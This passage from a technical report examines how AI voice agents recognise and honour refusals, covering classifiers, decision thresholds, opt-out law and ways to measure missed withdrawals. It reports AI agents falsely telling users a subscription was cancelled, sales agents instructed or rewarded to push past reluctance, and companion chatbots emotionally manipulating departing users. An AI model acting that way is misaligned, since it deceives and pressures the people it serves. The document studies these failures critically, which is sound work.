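None of these studies reports how often software recognizes refusal phrases from each speaker group, although companies may have such figures privately. Most of the methods needed to measure this already exist. Fair-Speech has people from different groups reading the same sentences, but Ginjala and colleagues scored the transcripts by word error rate (WER) rather than meaning. Li and Ray scored meaning on real telephone calls, but didn't break down the results by accent. *VoiceCodeBench* (2026) tests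 whether software recovers 1,482 specific items, such as email addresses and product codes, from recordings of 85 speakers. A tester could use the same approach with "take me off your list" as the item to recover.

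## Working out that an indirect remark is a refusal

Even if the agent in the survey call had fallen silent at once and transcribed "I'm actually about to eat" correctly, the system would still have to work out that the man wanted to end the call. Developers can compare his words with a list of phrases, train a classifier to sort remarks by purpose, or have a large language model read the conversation. All three methods do worse when speech recognition garbles the words, but each can also fail on a perfect transcript.

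Suppose a voice agent phones a woman and asks, "Do you have a few minutes to hear about our new broadband plans?" The table compares the methods on four possible replies. The results are invented but plausible.

| Her reply | What it probably covers | Keyword list | Classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take me off your list." | All future calls | Caught | Opt out (0.97) | Wants no more calls |
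| "I'm good, thanks." | The offer, and so this call | Missed | Unknown | Declines the offer |
| "Now's not great." | This call | Missed | Unknown | Wants to end this call |
| "Can my daughter call you back?" | Her own part in this call | Missed | Arrange a callback (0.88) | Depends on the rest of the call |

### Keyword lists

A developer lists phrases such as "take me off", "stop calling" and "not interested", and the software searches each remark for them. This method is fast and predictable, and anyone can see why it flagged a remark. On this call, it catches only the first reply.

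Adding the other three replies to the list would cause false alarms. "I'm good, thanks" is also an answer to "How are you today?", and "not great" might describe the woman's current broadband. Negation also causes false alarms, because "Don't take me off your list" contains "take me off".

A keyword rule can misread even an answer that contains a plain "yes" or "no". *Interpreting Indirect Answers to Yes-No Questions in Multiple Languages* (2023) describes rules that labeled answers containing such words as yes or no in five languages. The rules were right 93% to 97% of the time in four languages, but only 67% of the time in Hindi. These precision figures exclude answers without a keyword, which is where most polite refusals would be.

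Researchers still use phrase lists to decide how a conversation ended. *SmartSalesBench* (Teja, Reddy et al., 2026) simulated thousands of smartphone sales conversations. It recorded a sale if the simulated buyer used one of 18 phrases, such as "yes go ahead", or responded positively soon after the agent mentioned a payment link. Each buyer also had a list of "hard-no" phrases that ended the conversation early. If a buyer declined in different words, the agent could keep selling until the conversation reached its turn limit.

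### Classifiers with an "unknown" class

An intent classifier learns from remarks that people have already labelled. It gives each new remark a score for every intent it knows, and the scores add up to 1. A typical rule is:

if the highest score ≥ threshold, choose that intent; otherwise, choose "unknown"

Suppose the threshold is 0.7 and the classifier sees only the woman's latest remark. For "I'm good, thanks", it might give 0.55 to "positive answer" and 0.40 to "declines offer". Neither reaches the threshold, so the result is "unknown", which is reasonable because the remark is ambiguous without the question before it.

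The classifier can also miss a refusal by splitting its score between intents. For "Now's not great", it might give 0.40 to "end this call", 0.35 to "call me later" and 0.25 to "complaint". No single score reaches the threshold, so the result is again "unknown", even though the two intents that would end the call add up to 0.75. The developer can fix this by adding up the scores of all the withdrawal intents before applying the threshold. The right threshold depends on what the agent will do once a remark passes it.

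A threshold doesn't catch mistakes that the classifier makes with high confidence. The classifier gives "Can my daughter call you back?" a score of 0.88 for "arrange a callback", which is correct but incomplete. The agent may then keep the woman on the line while it asks for her daughter's name, number and preferred time. She is both offering a later call and trying to end this one, so the classifier needs to be able to give her remark two labels.

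The "unknown" class is only useful if the software responds to it sensibly. If an agent repeats its question after every unknown remark, someone who has already refused indirectly will have to refuse again. The classifier's scores also need checking against labelled calls. A classifier trained on typed messages may be much too confident about speech, so when it gives a score of 0.9, it may be right far less than 90% of the time.

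### Language models that read the whole conversation

A developer can give a large language model the transcript so far and ask whether the person is trying to stop something, and if so, what. The transcript includes the agent's question, which makes a reply like "I'm good, thanks" easy to interpret. The model can also use things the person said several minutes earlier.

The earlier conversation helps most in interpreting the remark about the daughter. If the woman has explained that her daughter handles the bills, she probably wants her daughter to ring. If she has said twice that she is busy, the daughter may be an excuse. In both cases she wants to stop talking now, so the agent can end the call without working out which she meant. Which she meant does affect whether the company should expect another call or make one.

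Language models are usually slower and less predictable than phrase lists, and a small change in their instructions can change the result. A cautious design would use both. The phrase list would catch "take me off your list" every time, regardless of the language model's output, and the language model would handle remarks that the list missed.

### What tests of indirect answers have found

Most of the relevant research concerns indirect answers to yes/no questions. *Indirect Question Answering in English, German and Bavarian* (Winkler, Blaschke and Plank, 2026) cites an earlier finding that 77% of five-minute telephone conversations contained at least one such answer.

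*I'd rather just go to bed* (Louis, Roth and Radlinski, 2020) introduced Circa, the best-known dataset of indirect answers, which contains 34,268 question-answer pairs. Paid participants wrote yes/no questions for ten everyday situations, and others answered without saying "yes" or "no". Five more people then judged how the questioner would understand each answer. When the question was "Are you interested in fishing this weekend?" and the answer was "It's supposed to rain", all five chose "probably no".

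Louis and colleagues trained versions of BERT, a language model that is tiny by current standards, to predict these judgements. The best version picked the correct label out of six 85% of the time. Its F-score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100, was 87 for "no" but only 18 for "probably no".

Most of the mistakes behind the 18 would do little harm in a system that only has to notice a refusal, because the models labelled 69% of the "probably no" answers as plain "no". When the researchers merged the two labels, the best model's F-score for "no" was 88.5.

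The results also support considering more than the last remark. With four labels, a model given only the answer was right 82% of the time, compared with 88% for one also given the question. "I have plenty of energy" sounds positive, but it means "no" if someone has just asked, "Do you need a nap?"

Circa's conversations differ from a sales call because the speakers are friends, colleagues and neighbours, and the researchers told the judges to assume that the conversations were casual and cooperative. With six labels, a model's accuracy fell to 74% in the hardest situation left out of its training. Every remark in Circa also answers a yes/no question, whereas the man in the survey call was asked for a number. A system trained on Circa would have no example of someone ignoring the question in order to leave.

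Results on newer datasets look much worse. Winkler and colleagues collected 438 questions and indirect answers from film subtitles and tested three small language models on them. When they trained the models on a few hundred film examples, or on 1,500 written by GPT-4o-mini, none did better in English than always guessing "yes", which would be right 41.8% of the time. Always guessing "yes" would also miss every refusal, so accuracy is a poor measure here. Adding about 5,900 examples from the television series *Friends* raised English accuracy to 46.3%.

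These figures are a good reason not to build a refusal classifier from a few hundred examples. Winkler and colleagues did not test large language models as classifiers, so the figures are weak evidence about those models. They note that earlier researchers had found that much larger models matched or beat people on a related task. Nobody seems to have published a Circa score for the newest commercial models, so the 2020 figures are little help in judging what a current voice agent can do.

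People disagree about these answers too, which limits how well a model can score against their labels. Two experts labelled 100 of the English film examples, and their kappa (agreement corrected for chance) was 0.53, rising to 0.70 when only "yes" and "no" remained.

### When a polite "maybe" means no

Larger models still sometimes take indirect remarks literally. In *VakyArth*, Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 578 items that native speakers had written in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. In one Hindi item, a woman responds to an invitation with "dekhte hain, try karungi" ("let's see, I'll try"). Hindi speakers recognise this as a polite refusal, but models predicted that she intended to come.

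Reading remarks literally can also cause false alarms. In a Malayalam item, a young relative accepts money at a wedding while saying, "This wasn't necessary." The models took this as a real refusal. They also misread a ritual farewell that literally means "I will go and come back" as a promise to return at once. A voice agent that made the second mistake might stay on the line and wait.

Singh and colleagues describe these as examples of wider patterns, so the examples show that the errors happen but not how often a model misses a refusal. All the items were text. The five models had between 8 billion and 111 billion parameters and did not include the leading commercial ones.

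Every model did better in every language when it chose among four interpretations than when it judged whether a given statement followed from the text. Guessing can't explain this, because a guess is right less often with four interpretations (one time in four) than with the three possible judgements (one time in three). A developer might therefore get better results by offering the model specific interpretations, such as "the user wants to end this call" and "the user wants a shorter explanation", than by asking whether the user has withdrawn consent. But the two formats used different items, so this approach needs testing on refusals.

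*Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts* (2025) reports a similar weakness in models, which did relatively badly on indirect requests. The study attributes this to their reliance on literal meaning. "Now's not great" is an indirect request because the woman describes her situation and leaves the agent to work out what she wants it to do.

A model that can explain what "Now's not great" means when asked may also fail to act on it while selling broadband. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) tested whether AI agents respected things that users had left unsaid, such as a wish for privacy. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, passed about 48% of the scenarios. Giving models more time to reason added at most about 1.5 percentage points. The test did not involve refusals, and newer models have since replaced the ones it covered.

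### Collections of refusals

Training or testing a detector requires labelled refusals. Three collections come close to what a voice agent needs.

| Collection | Closest labels | Size | Results for those labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circa, from Louis and colleagues | "No"; "probably no" | 10,829; 1,160 written answers | F-scores of 87 and 18 |
| HumDial, from Zhao and colleagues | Negation or dissatisfaction; silence or termination | 2,011; 2,012 recordings | Combined with other interruptions |
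| Simulated car-sales calls, from Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *IB-RL* | Polite refusal; explicit refusal; hang-up | 1,500 calls for each sales agent | Not scored |

HumDial has the advantage of real voices, with about 1,200 training recordings in each of its two classes. But a classifier trained on its mixed "silence or termination" class would learn to treat "stop talking for a moment" and "talk later" as the same.

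Wang and colleagues trained an AI agent to sell cars by phone but tested it in text conversations. The agent tries to get the customer to agree to follow-up contact on WeChat, a Chinese messaging app. In the tests, another language model plays the customer and picks an action, such as "polite refusal" or "explicit refusal", before writing the customer's words.

Each simulated refusal comes with a label. A researcher could give a detector only the words and calculate its recall separately for polite and explicit refusals. Wang and colleagues used the labels to measure sales success, so their results don't include these recall figures.

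Two people read 200 of the conversations without seeing the recorded outcome and judged whether the customer had really agreed to the contact. Their judgments matched in 88% of the conversations. In 11 of the 91 conversations with a recorded agreement, at least one reader saw no consent. This tested recognition of agreement, not refusal, but it suggests that a system could also mistake reluctant politeness for consent.

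None of the three collections gives a recall figure for "end this call" or "never call me again". Call-centre companies probably have far more examples than researchers do, in their records of customers who asked to be taken off a list.

### Tone, hesitation and pauses

Tone can make clear what an ambiguous remark means. Winkler and colleagues found that many of the answers from films they had labelled as lacking context would have been clear to someone who heard the actor's intonation.

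HumDial separately tests how well systems follow a speaker's emotions over several turns. The best team scored 4.97 out of 5 for tracking emotional changes. But actors performed scripts in which an event disrupted the speaker's initial mood, so the words gave strong clues, and a system could do well mostly by understanding the story. The test also doesn't measure how systems perform when a speaker's voice conflicts with their words.

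A better test would use pairs of recordings with identical words. An actor might say "Yeah, that's fine" willingly in one and reluctantly in the other. A system that used only the transcript would have to label both the same, so it would be right exactly half the time. Any accuracy above 50% would have to come from the sound. Listeners should first confirm that they can hear the difference, because actors may exaggerate it.

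Tone should count for less when a person says no than when they say yes. If the woman says "No thanks!" in a cheerful voice, she has still refused, and a system that gave her tone more weight than her words would ignore people's refusals because they were polite. If she says "yes" in a flat voice, the system has a reason to be careful, but she may just be tired.

A pause adds only a little. Suppose one reply in ten is a refusal, and that 25% of refusals and 9% of acceptances start after more than 700 milliseconds, as in the calls that Kendrick and Torreira timed. The chance that a slow reply is a refusal is then:

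(0.10 × 0.25) / (0.10 × 0.25 + 0.90 × 0.09) ≈ 0.24

So a slow start to a reply raises the chance of refusal from 10% to about 24%. That could decide how the system interprets an ambiguous remark such as "I'm good, thanks", but about three out of four slow replies would still be acceptances. The system must also subtract any delay on the line and allow for people who always pause before replying, including many people with aphasia.

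Developers can give some of this information to a language model without using an audio model. The software already measures the gap before each reply, so it can add a note such as "1.2-second pause" to the transcript. It can also keep the "um"s that transcription services often remove. These details are easy to add, although they wouldn't capture a weary voice.

### When the agent's job is to sell

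An agent's instructions can make it continue even when it has understood a remark. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the sales agent's instructions treat a busy customer differently from one who refuses. If the customer is busy, the agent should shorten its message to one key sentence and wait until the customer declines again before offering to call at a better time or ending the call. After an explicit refusal, it may make one light attempt to change the customer's mind, then must end the call.

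An agent that followed these rules would respond to "Now's not great" with a short sales pitch. It would have correctly interpreted the remark as "busy" and done what its developers asked. Better language understanding wouldn't help, because "busy" isn't a refusal under these rules. An evaluator who sees only the reply can't tell whether the agent misunderstood the woman or followed instructions to persist.

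Training can add to the pressure. Wang and colleagues based 80% of the sales agent's reward on the outcome of the whole conversation. Their best agent got a WeChat contact at least once in three tries from 448 of 500 simulated customers (89.6%). Only 52 customers never agreed, so at least 81 of the 133 who had left their details by accident agreed at least once.

This doesn't show that the agent overrode their refusals. Simulated customers may give in more easily than real ones, and some may have agreed because the agent answered their questions well. The simulation also penalised pressure by lowering the customer's scores for willingness, trust and patience if the agent kept asking for the contact after an explicit refusal. Continuing a long pitch to a busy customer lowered willingness and trust by less, so an excuse counted as a weaker refusal.

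Other sales tests also treat reluctance as something for the agent to overcome. In one of Teja and colleagues' experiments, a store manager who could offer a bigger discount was brought in when interest was low after several turns. This made almost no difference to sales, which fell by 0.8 percentage points. Raising the limit on conversation length from five turns to ten had a much larger effect, increasing the share of conversations in which the simulated buyers agreed to a purchase from 16.1% to 44.4%. With a limit of twenty turns, the share was 42.6%. These figures would give a company a reason to keep people talking past the fifth turn, although real buyers can hang up.

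*Sell More, Play Less* (2026) uses a language model to score sales agents from 0 to 10 on how far they advance the deal. The scoring instructions count resolved objections in the agent's favour and a withdrawn commitment against it, so an agent that politely let a reluctant customer go would tend to score badly. The score is a sensible measure of selling, but a developer who used it alone would select agents that resist withdrawals.

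Tannenbaum (2026), in *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)*, gave a small model, GPT-5-nano, the same five invented shopping scenarios once as a general assistant and once as a sales representative, changing only the instructions. The model pushed a concrete next step in two scenarios as an assistant and in all five as a sales representative. If the instructions had no effect, the three scenarios where the roles differed would all go in the expected direction by chance one time in eight. No customer in these scenarios tried to refuse, and Tannenbaum works for a company with an interest in AI sales.

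None of these studies measures how often a sales instruction leads a model to treat a refusal as an objection. A direct test would give one model the same transcripts twice, once with a sales instruction and once with a neutral one, and record how it interprets the last remark and what it replies. A change in interpretation would show that the instruction affected the model's understanding, while a change in the reply alone would show that the model recognised the refusal and continued anyway.

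Developers can reduce the first problem by having the person's remarks interpreted by a separate model that has no sales target and doesn't write the replies. This would not affect the second problem unless the separate model can also stop the model that is selling.

### Does "cancel" rule out a discount?

An agent can misjudge a refusal even when it hasn't been told to sell anything. *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) tested personal agents, which act for a user on websites and apps. In some tests, the user asked the agent to cancel a subscription. The website then warned about lost benefits, offered a discount or a one-month pause, and showed an exit survey before allowing the cancellation.

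The 17 models each went through this process 79 times under each of two sets of instructions. In one set, the user had said in advance not to accept offers, discounts or pauses, and the agents accepted none in 1,343 attempts. The other set left out that rule but kept the request "Please cancel my ...". Under those instructions, agents accepted 58 offers and 110 pauses, so 168 of 1,343 attempts (12.5%) ended with the user still subscribed.

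Models varied widely around this average. Gemma-4-E2B accepted an offer or pause every time, Nemotron-3.5-30B-A3B did so 84% of the time and Qwen3.5-2B 28%. OLMo-3.1-32B did so once, and the other 13 models never did. Most models therefore treated a request to cancel as ruling out a pause. Liu tested only models that anyone can download, so the results don't cover the leading commercial agents.

These agents worked for the person who was leaving, and they read a clear written request. They misjudged its scope, treating "cancel" as leaving room for a cheaper subscription or a shorter break. A company's voice agent could make the same mistake by answering "take me off your list" with an offer of fewer calls. People shouldn't have to list every alternative they are refusing, particularly when they can't know what the company will suggest.

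Across both sets of instructions, 440 attempts ended without a cancellation, and in 184 of them agents falsely told the user that the subscription was cancelled.

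## What the system does once it suspects a refusal

Suppose the man in the survey call says, "I'm actually about to eat", and the system estimates an 80% chance that he wants to end the call. The agent can say goodbye, carry on with the survey or ask him what he wants. The best choice depends on that percentage and on how much harm each mistake would do.

### When stopping is the better bet

Let p be the probability that a remark is a withdrawal. If the agent stops and the person was happy to continue, the false alarm has a cost, C_FP. If the agent carries on and the person wanted to stop, the miss has a cost, C_FN. Correct decisions cost nothing. The average cost of each choice is then:

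stopping: (1 − p) × C_FP

carrying on: p × C_FN

Stopping is cheaper when (1 − p) × C_FP is less than p × C_FN. Adding p × C_FP to both sides and dividing by the sum of the two costs gives the rule:

stop if p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the agent should stop whenever the probability of a refusal is above 1/(1 + 10), or about 0.09. This means it should sometimes stop even when the person probably wants to continue.

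The formula doesn't determine how to weight the two errors. A sales company might give a lost sale a weight of 5 and an annoyed customer a weight of 1, which raises the threshold to 0.83. The man's 80% would then no longer be enough to end the call. A false alarm mostly harms the company, while a miss mostly harms the person on the phone, so a company that chooses both weights has a reason to give false alarms too much weight.

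The rule also works less well when the classifier's scores are unreliable. If one in five remarks scored at 0.05 is really a withdrawal, the agent will carry on with people it should have let go.

If the agent ends the call at a threshold of 0.09, ten in eleven of the people whose remarks sit exactly at that level would have been willing to stay. The agent can also take other actions, some of which do much less harm when the suspicion is wrong. The table keeps the penalty for a miss at 10 and uses invented penalties for false alarms.

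| What the agent does | Cost of a false alarm | Do it if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Falls silent and listens | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Ends the call | 1 | 0.09 |
| Stops all future calls, including fraud alerts | 5 | 0.33 |

An agent can therefore fall silent on a faint suspicion and use what the person says next to decide about the rest.

### Asking first

The agent could also ask, "Shall I let you go?" Suppose the question always settles the matter, and the time and irritation it causes count as a loss of 0.3. If p is the probability that the person wants to stop, the expected loss is 10p from carrying on and 1 − p from stopping. Asking is therefore better than carrying on when p is above 0.03, and better than stopping when p is below 0.7.

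The next table applies this to three remarks, with invented probabilities.

| Remark | p | Cost of carrying on | Cost of asking | Cost of stopping | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "How long will this take?" | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.98 | Carry on |
| "I don't know if I wanna continue in this or not." | 0.4 | 4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Ask |
| "I'm actually about to eat." | 0.8 | 8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | Stop |

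If the system can ask whether the person wants to continue, the threshold for ending the call rises from 0.09 to 0.7, which keeps it from cutting off many willing people. Asking helps most at the old threshold, where stopping and carrying on each have an expected loss of about 0.91 and asking has a third of that. If the expected loss from asking were above 0.91, asking would never be worthwhile.

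The effect of an unclear answer depends on how the system words its question. A mumbled "mm", taken as a yes, ends the conversation after "Shall I let you go?" but continues it after "Are you happy to carry on?"

### When the question fails

Real questions don't always settle the matter. The software may mishear the answer, or the person may feel awkward and agree to stay. Suppose that one in ten people who want to leave are still on the call after the question. Asking now costs 0.3 plus the cost of those misses:

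0.3 + p × 0.1 × 10 = 0.3 + p

Asking has a lower expected loss than stopping only when p, the probability of a refusal, is below 0.35, half the earlier limit. The man who doesn't know whether he wants to continue has a p of 0.4, so the system now stops instead of asking him.

The limit also depends on how often the software mishears each group's answers. If the question fails for 5% of one group and 20% of another, asking is better than stopping up to about 0.47 for the first group but only up to about 0.23 for the second. Setting a different threshold for each accent would require the system to guess people's accents, which would introduce more errors. A company could more safely use the lower limit for everyone and accept that some conversations would end unnecessarily. It could also let people answer by pressing a key.

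Even when the agent hears the answer perfectly, its question makes the person refuse twice. Time pressure can make this worse. Seymour and colleagues point out that Alexa prompted users again if they didn't answer within eight seconds, including when it asked for their personal data. They also argue that people who have already put effort into an interaction tend to agree so as not to waste it. Someone who has answered nine of ten survey questions may agree to continue for much the same reason.

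Some companion chatbots recognize a goodbye and try to keep the user from leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined the replies to 1,200 goodbyes across six popular apps. Five of the apps responded with emotional manipulation 37% of the time on average, while the sixth, Flourish, never did. The manipulative replies included complaints that the user was leaving too soon, attempts to make the user feel guilty, and hints about something the user would miss. In role-play, a character might grab the user's arm.

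Most of these replies make sense only as responses to a goodbye, so better language understanding wouldn't prevent them. But some carried on as though the user had said nothing about leaving, and those could be either a tactic or a failure to detect the goodbye.

In experiments with 3,300 American adults, De Freitas and colleagues found that manipulative replies increased people's activity in the chat after they said goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger explained the increase better than enjoyment did. A developer therefore can't assume that a person who keeps talking after "Are you sure?" has changed their mind.

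The audit covered typed conversations, and nobody seems to have published the same audit for spoken goodbyes. An appeal to guilt may be harder to resist in a warm voice, or it may be easier to escape because the person can hang up.

A simple rule that minimizes expected penalties can also keep an agent asking forever. If p is 0.5 and the person answers "well...", p may still be 0.5, so the agent asks again under the rule. The penalty for each question is small, but five questions add up to 1.5, more than the penalty for a false alarm. The agent should ask once, and treat silence or another unclear answer as a wish to leave.

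The FCC is considering a joint proposal from two industry groups and the National Consumer Law Center that would let a company call someone by the end of the next business day to confirm their request to stop calls. The confirmation call might catch a misheard request, but a person who has just asked a company to stop calling may reasonably take another call as proof that it didn't listen.

### When stopping could do harm

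Suppose a voice agent phones a woman the day after an operation, and she says, "I'm fine, I've got to go", before it has asked whether her wound is bleeding. If she would have stayed for one more question, ending the call could harm her far more than an unwanted minute on the phone would. With the weights reversed, so that wrongly ending the call counts as ten times as bad as wrongly continuing it, the threshold for stopping rises to a 0.91 probability that she wants to stop.

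The FCC narrowed its rules because of a similar concern about future calls, so that an objection to payment reminders doesn't also have to stop fraud alerts, appointment reminders or warnings of power cuts. Its draft order cites an American Bankers Association survey in which 62% of respondents worried that a broad rule would stop their bank's messages, including fraud alerts. The survey is evidence that people value these messages, but it comes from an interested party and doesn't measure how many people had lost one.

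These reasons justify care when the agent is unsure what a person wants, but they are much weaker grounds for keeping someone on the line who has clearly asked to stop. When a refusal is clear, p is close to 1 and therefore above even the 0.91 threshold, and "I've got to go" may well be clear enough. The agent can give the woman one sentence of essential information, such as the number to ring if the bleeding gets worse, and then hang up. A nurse can phone her later.

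If the agent suspects that the speaker is confused or in danger, it should quickly bring in another person and not keep the speaker talking while it decides. Someone who tells an emergency line "I have to go" may be leaving a burning building or hiding from an attacker, so prolonging the call can also do harm.

Companies may stretch any exception for urgent calls. Manatt's *Request to Stop Text Messages Trumps Emergency Exception* describes a healthcare company that sent someone four more messages after they texted "STOP", then relied on the legal exception for emergencies. A federal judge in Florida let the recipient's claim proceed. The case was about texts and at an early stage, but it illustrates why a company should list in advance which messages count as urgent. "Medical" is too broad a category because it would include a reminder to book a check-up.

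### From the goodbye to the calling list

Suppose the agent correctly decides that the woman who heard about broadband wants no more calls. It says, "Of course, I'll take you off our list." The software still has to cancel any speech it has already generated, end the call and record her request.

Sometimes the system transfers the call to a human colleague. That is the right response to "I don't want to talk to a robot", which withdraws consent to talking with the AI but perhaps not to the call. It can be the wrong response to "I don't want this", especially if the colleague sees only a note that the customer was busy. The customer would then have to refuse again, to someone who may have a sales target. The note should quote the customer's refusal and say what it applied to.

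The company then has to update every system that might call her. Her number may be on one list for phone calls and another for texts, and companies told the FCC that processing requests across separate channels and platforms was a significant burden. A request may also cover less than the person expects. Under the existing rules for sales calls, it normally applies to the company that called, and to an affiliated company only if the person would reasonably expect it to. One electricity industry group wants the FCC to confirm that a request covers only the telephone number it concerns, so someone who says "stop calling me" on her mobile might still get calls on her home phone.

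American rules give callers a reasonable time to act on an opt-out, up to ten business days. The October 2026 changes kept that limit, but the FCC has asked whether to shorten it. The joint proposal would allow seven business days, or longer if the caller can show that it reasonably needs more time. Both limits are generous for software that can update a database in a second. Banks may send fraud alerts without consent, but the rules already require them to act "immediately" when someone opts out of those alerts.

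A deadline also helps little if a request never reaches the company making the calls. The National Consumer Law Center's *Reply Comments in Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2024), filed with three other groups, reports complaints about medical offices whose prerecorded appointment reminders seem impossible to stop. Many offices reportedly say that an outside contractor makes the calls and that they cannot pass on a patient's request.

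The filing gives no figures, so it doesn't show how common this is. But better speech recognition wouldn't fix the failure it describes, because the patient has spoken to a person who understood, and that person can't reach the dialling system.

The National Consumer Law Center wants every call with an artificial or prerecorded voice to include an automated way to opt out. Patients could then opt out through the system that is calling them. This would also leave a record, which would help in debt collection, where the two sides often dispute whether the person asked for the calls to stop. A voice agent that handles its own opt-outs could do the same, provided the contractor running it shares the request with the company and its other contractors. Otherwise the calls may resume when the company changes contractors.

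### Does one "stop" cover everything?

Even a request that reaches every list may not stop every call. The 2024 rules' "revoke-all" requirement would make a company treat an objection to one kind of message as an objection to all its automated calls and texts that need consent. Most of the 2024 rules took effect in April 2025, but the FCC postponed revoke-all by a year. *Important "Robocall" Regulatory Updates* (Hutnik and Wainwright, 2026) explains that the FCC postponed it again in January 2026, to January 31, 2027. The ten-day limit stayed in force during both postponements.

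The FCC abandoned its revoke-all rule before it applied and replaced it with a category-by-category rule, according to *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes*.

Consumer groups also wanted to change revoke-all, provided companies tell people about the narrower meaning and give them an automated way to stop everything. The FCC has asked for comments on requiring a single "stop everything" option but has not adopted that requirement. For now, someone who wants no informational calls may have to object to several kinds separately, which the FCC describes in its draft as a minimal burden.

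A voice agent can do better than this minimum. If a woman responds to a payment reminder with "Stop calling me", it could say, "I'll stop all our automated calls. Would you like to keep fraud alerts?" If she hangs up without answering, the company stops all automated calls, including fraud alerts. She loses the alerts only after a warning, and she doesn't have to guess how the company categorizes its calls.

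In *Zagury v. Puragain Water* (2026), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, Natalie Zagury says she answered a water-treatment company's marketing texts with "Stop" and "Remove" on December 1, 2025. The company texted back that she had opted out. By her account, it then phoned her 21 times between that day and January 9, and she ignored the calls.

The company argued that she had opted out of texts but not calls. In August 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to dismiss the main claims, holding that whether "Stop" reasonably conveyed a wish to end all communication was a question of fact to settle later in the case. So the ruling doesn't establish that a texted "Stop" always covers calls, or that the company broke the law.

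*Court Holds A “Stop” Request to a Text Message May Revoke Consent* (2026), a post on the law-firm blog TCPAWorld, objects that the judge relied on part of the FCC's rules that was not yet in effect. That criticism is fair, but it applies to only part of her reasoning. She acknowledged the doubt and also relied on the FCC's 2015 position that people may revoke consent by any reasonable means. The post says she was probably right to leave that question for later, but adds that courts no longer have to follow the FCC's rulings.

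If Zagury's dates are right, 14 of the 21 calls came within ten business days of her request. A company that phones someone almost daily can therefore make most of its unwanted calls before the federal deadline passes. Bloom noted that Florida's law has no such grace period for calls.

The judge also described how the company could have resolved the ambiguity. The FCC's rules had allowed one confirmation text, which, like the single clarifying question discussed earlier, could ask what the person wanted to stop. If the person didn't reply, the company had to treat the silence as a withdrawal and stop both automated calls and automated texts.

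The new rules appear to make the same dispute less likely for marketing, because objecting to a sales text now stops sales calls too.

### Consent by voice, withdrawal by app

A request can also fail because nobody has built a way to carry it out. Alexa, for example, has no voice command for revoking access to personal data, though users can grant it by voice. Seymour and colleagues reprint a 2022 example from Amazon in which a user says "I approve" to give a ride-hailing service their name, location and mobile number.

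To take that permission back, the user had to open a phone app and find the list of permissions. People who approved a request in the app saw this list as they did so, and could infer that they could return to change it. People who approved by voice never saw the list, so they might not realise that they could withdraw permission, even though the service could keep using it later. Amazon may have changed this since, but the same gap can appear in any voice agent whose developers build a way to give consent by voice before they build a way to withdraw it.

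The experts in the later study by Seymour and colleagues gave similarly high ratings to spoken revocation commands and to telling people, when they consent, how to withdraw. They were much less keen on regularly asking people to renew their consent, because they expected users to get tired of the question and stop paying attention, which is another reason to ask rarely.

The researchers recommend building the revocation command into the platform. Alexa's "stop" command already worked this way and ended an interaction with any outside service, regardless of how its developer had written it. This would protect people when a developer forgot to include a revocation command or preferred not to.

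The experts rated only descriptions of these features, so the study can't show how well people would use them. A fixed command would also work only for people who knew it. If someone said, "Actually, I'd rather the taxi people didn't have my number", the system would still have to recognise that as the same request.

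## How to measure missed withdrawals

Suppose a company checks its voice agent by listening to the 3,000 calls in which the agent detected a withdrawal and acted on it. In 2,700 of them, the person had withdrawn consent, so precision is 90%. But the company can't tell from these calls how many withdrawals the agent missed. If it missed 50, recall is 98%, and if it missed 5,000, recall is 35%.

Estimating recall requires listening to calls that the agent did not flag, where withdrawals are rare. Lawyers face the same problem when they search millions of documents for evidence. In *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, Grossman and Cormack (2021) criticise vendors who test only their own software and ignore what other stages of the search lose. A test of a voice agent should cover every stage, from everything people said aloud to what the company did about it.

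### What to count

An evaluator can count utterances, attempts or whole calls. An attempt is everything a person says to stop something, up to the agent's next response, so "Sorry, I've... I've got to go" is one attempt even if the software splits it into two utterances.

Suppose the man in the survey call says, "I'm actually about to eat", and the agent asks its next question. He says he needs to go, and the agent tells him there are only three questions left. He says goodbye, and the agent hangs up 34 seconds after his first attempt. The agent caught only the third attempt, so its recall is 33% if the evaluator counts every attempt, 100% if the evaluator counts calls, and 0% if the evaluator counts only first attempts.

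Recall over all attempts is hard to interpret, because the people whom the agent ignores most contribute the most attempts. Four other measures describe the man's experience better:

- **First-attempt recall:** the share of people whose first attempt works.
- **Recall by the end of the call:** the share who get what they asked for before the call ends, other than by hanging up.
- **Repeats:** how many more times each person had to ask.
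- **Time to compliance:** how long the company takes to do what the person asked, measured from the end of the first attempt.

The last measure depends on the scope of the request. A request to end the call takes effect when the line closes, but a request for no more calls takes effect only when the number comes off every list, which may be days later. As with stopping delays, the share of requests that take effect within a fixed time, such as ten seconds for ending a call, is more useful than the average time.

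Recall by the end of the call can look good even when first-attempt recall is poor. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, independently of the others, the chance of success within k attempts is:

1 − (1 − r)^k

If a system has 80% recall per attempt and attempts are independent, it will detect at least one of three attempts to withdraw consent 99% of the time. With 40% recall, that falls to 78%. If the two recall rates belong to two groups of speakers, the gap between the groups is 40 percentage points on the first attempt and 21 by the third. A company that reported only the third-attempt figures would hide about half of the gap, as well as how often people had to repeat themselves.

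A person's repeated attempts to withdraw are probably not independent, because software that mishears their accent once is likely to mishear it again. Suppose an agent catches every attempt by three-quarters of its callers but only 20% of attempts by the rest. First-attempt recall is still 80%, but recall after three attempts is only 87%, compared with 99% if the attempts were independent. No published study seems to have measured how often voice agents repeatedly miss the same person's refusals, so evaluators should count repeated misses directly instead of estimating them from first-attempt recall.

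### Estimating recall from unflagged calls

Suppose the company's 3,000 flagged calls came from a total of 100,000. Reviewers listen to 1,000 of the 97,000 unflagged calls, chosen at random, and find 5 in which the person tried to withdraw and the agent never complied. The estimate is:

share of unflagged calls with a miss: 5 / 1,000 = 0.5%

misses in all unflagged calls: 0.005 × 97,000 = 485

recall: 2,700 / (2,700 + 485) ≈ 85%

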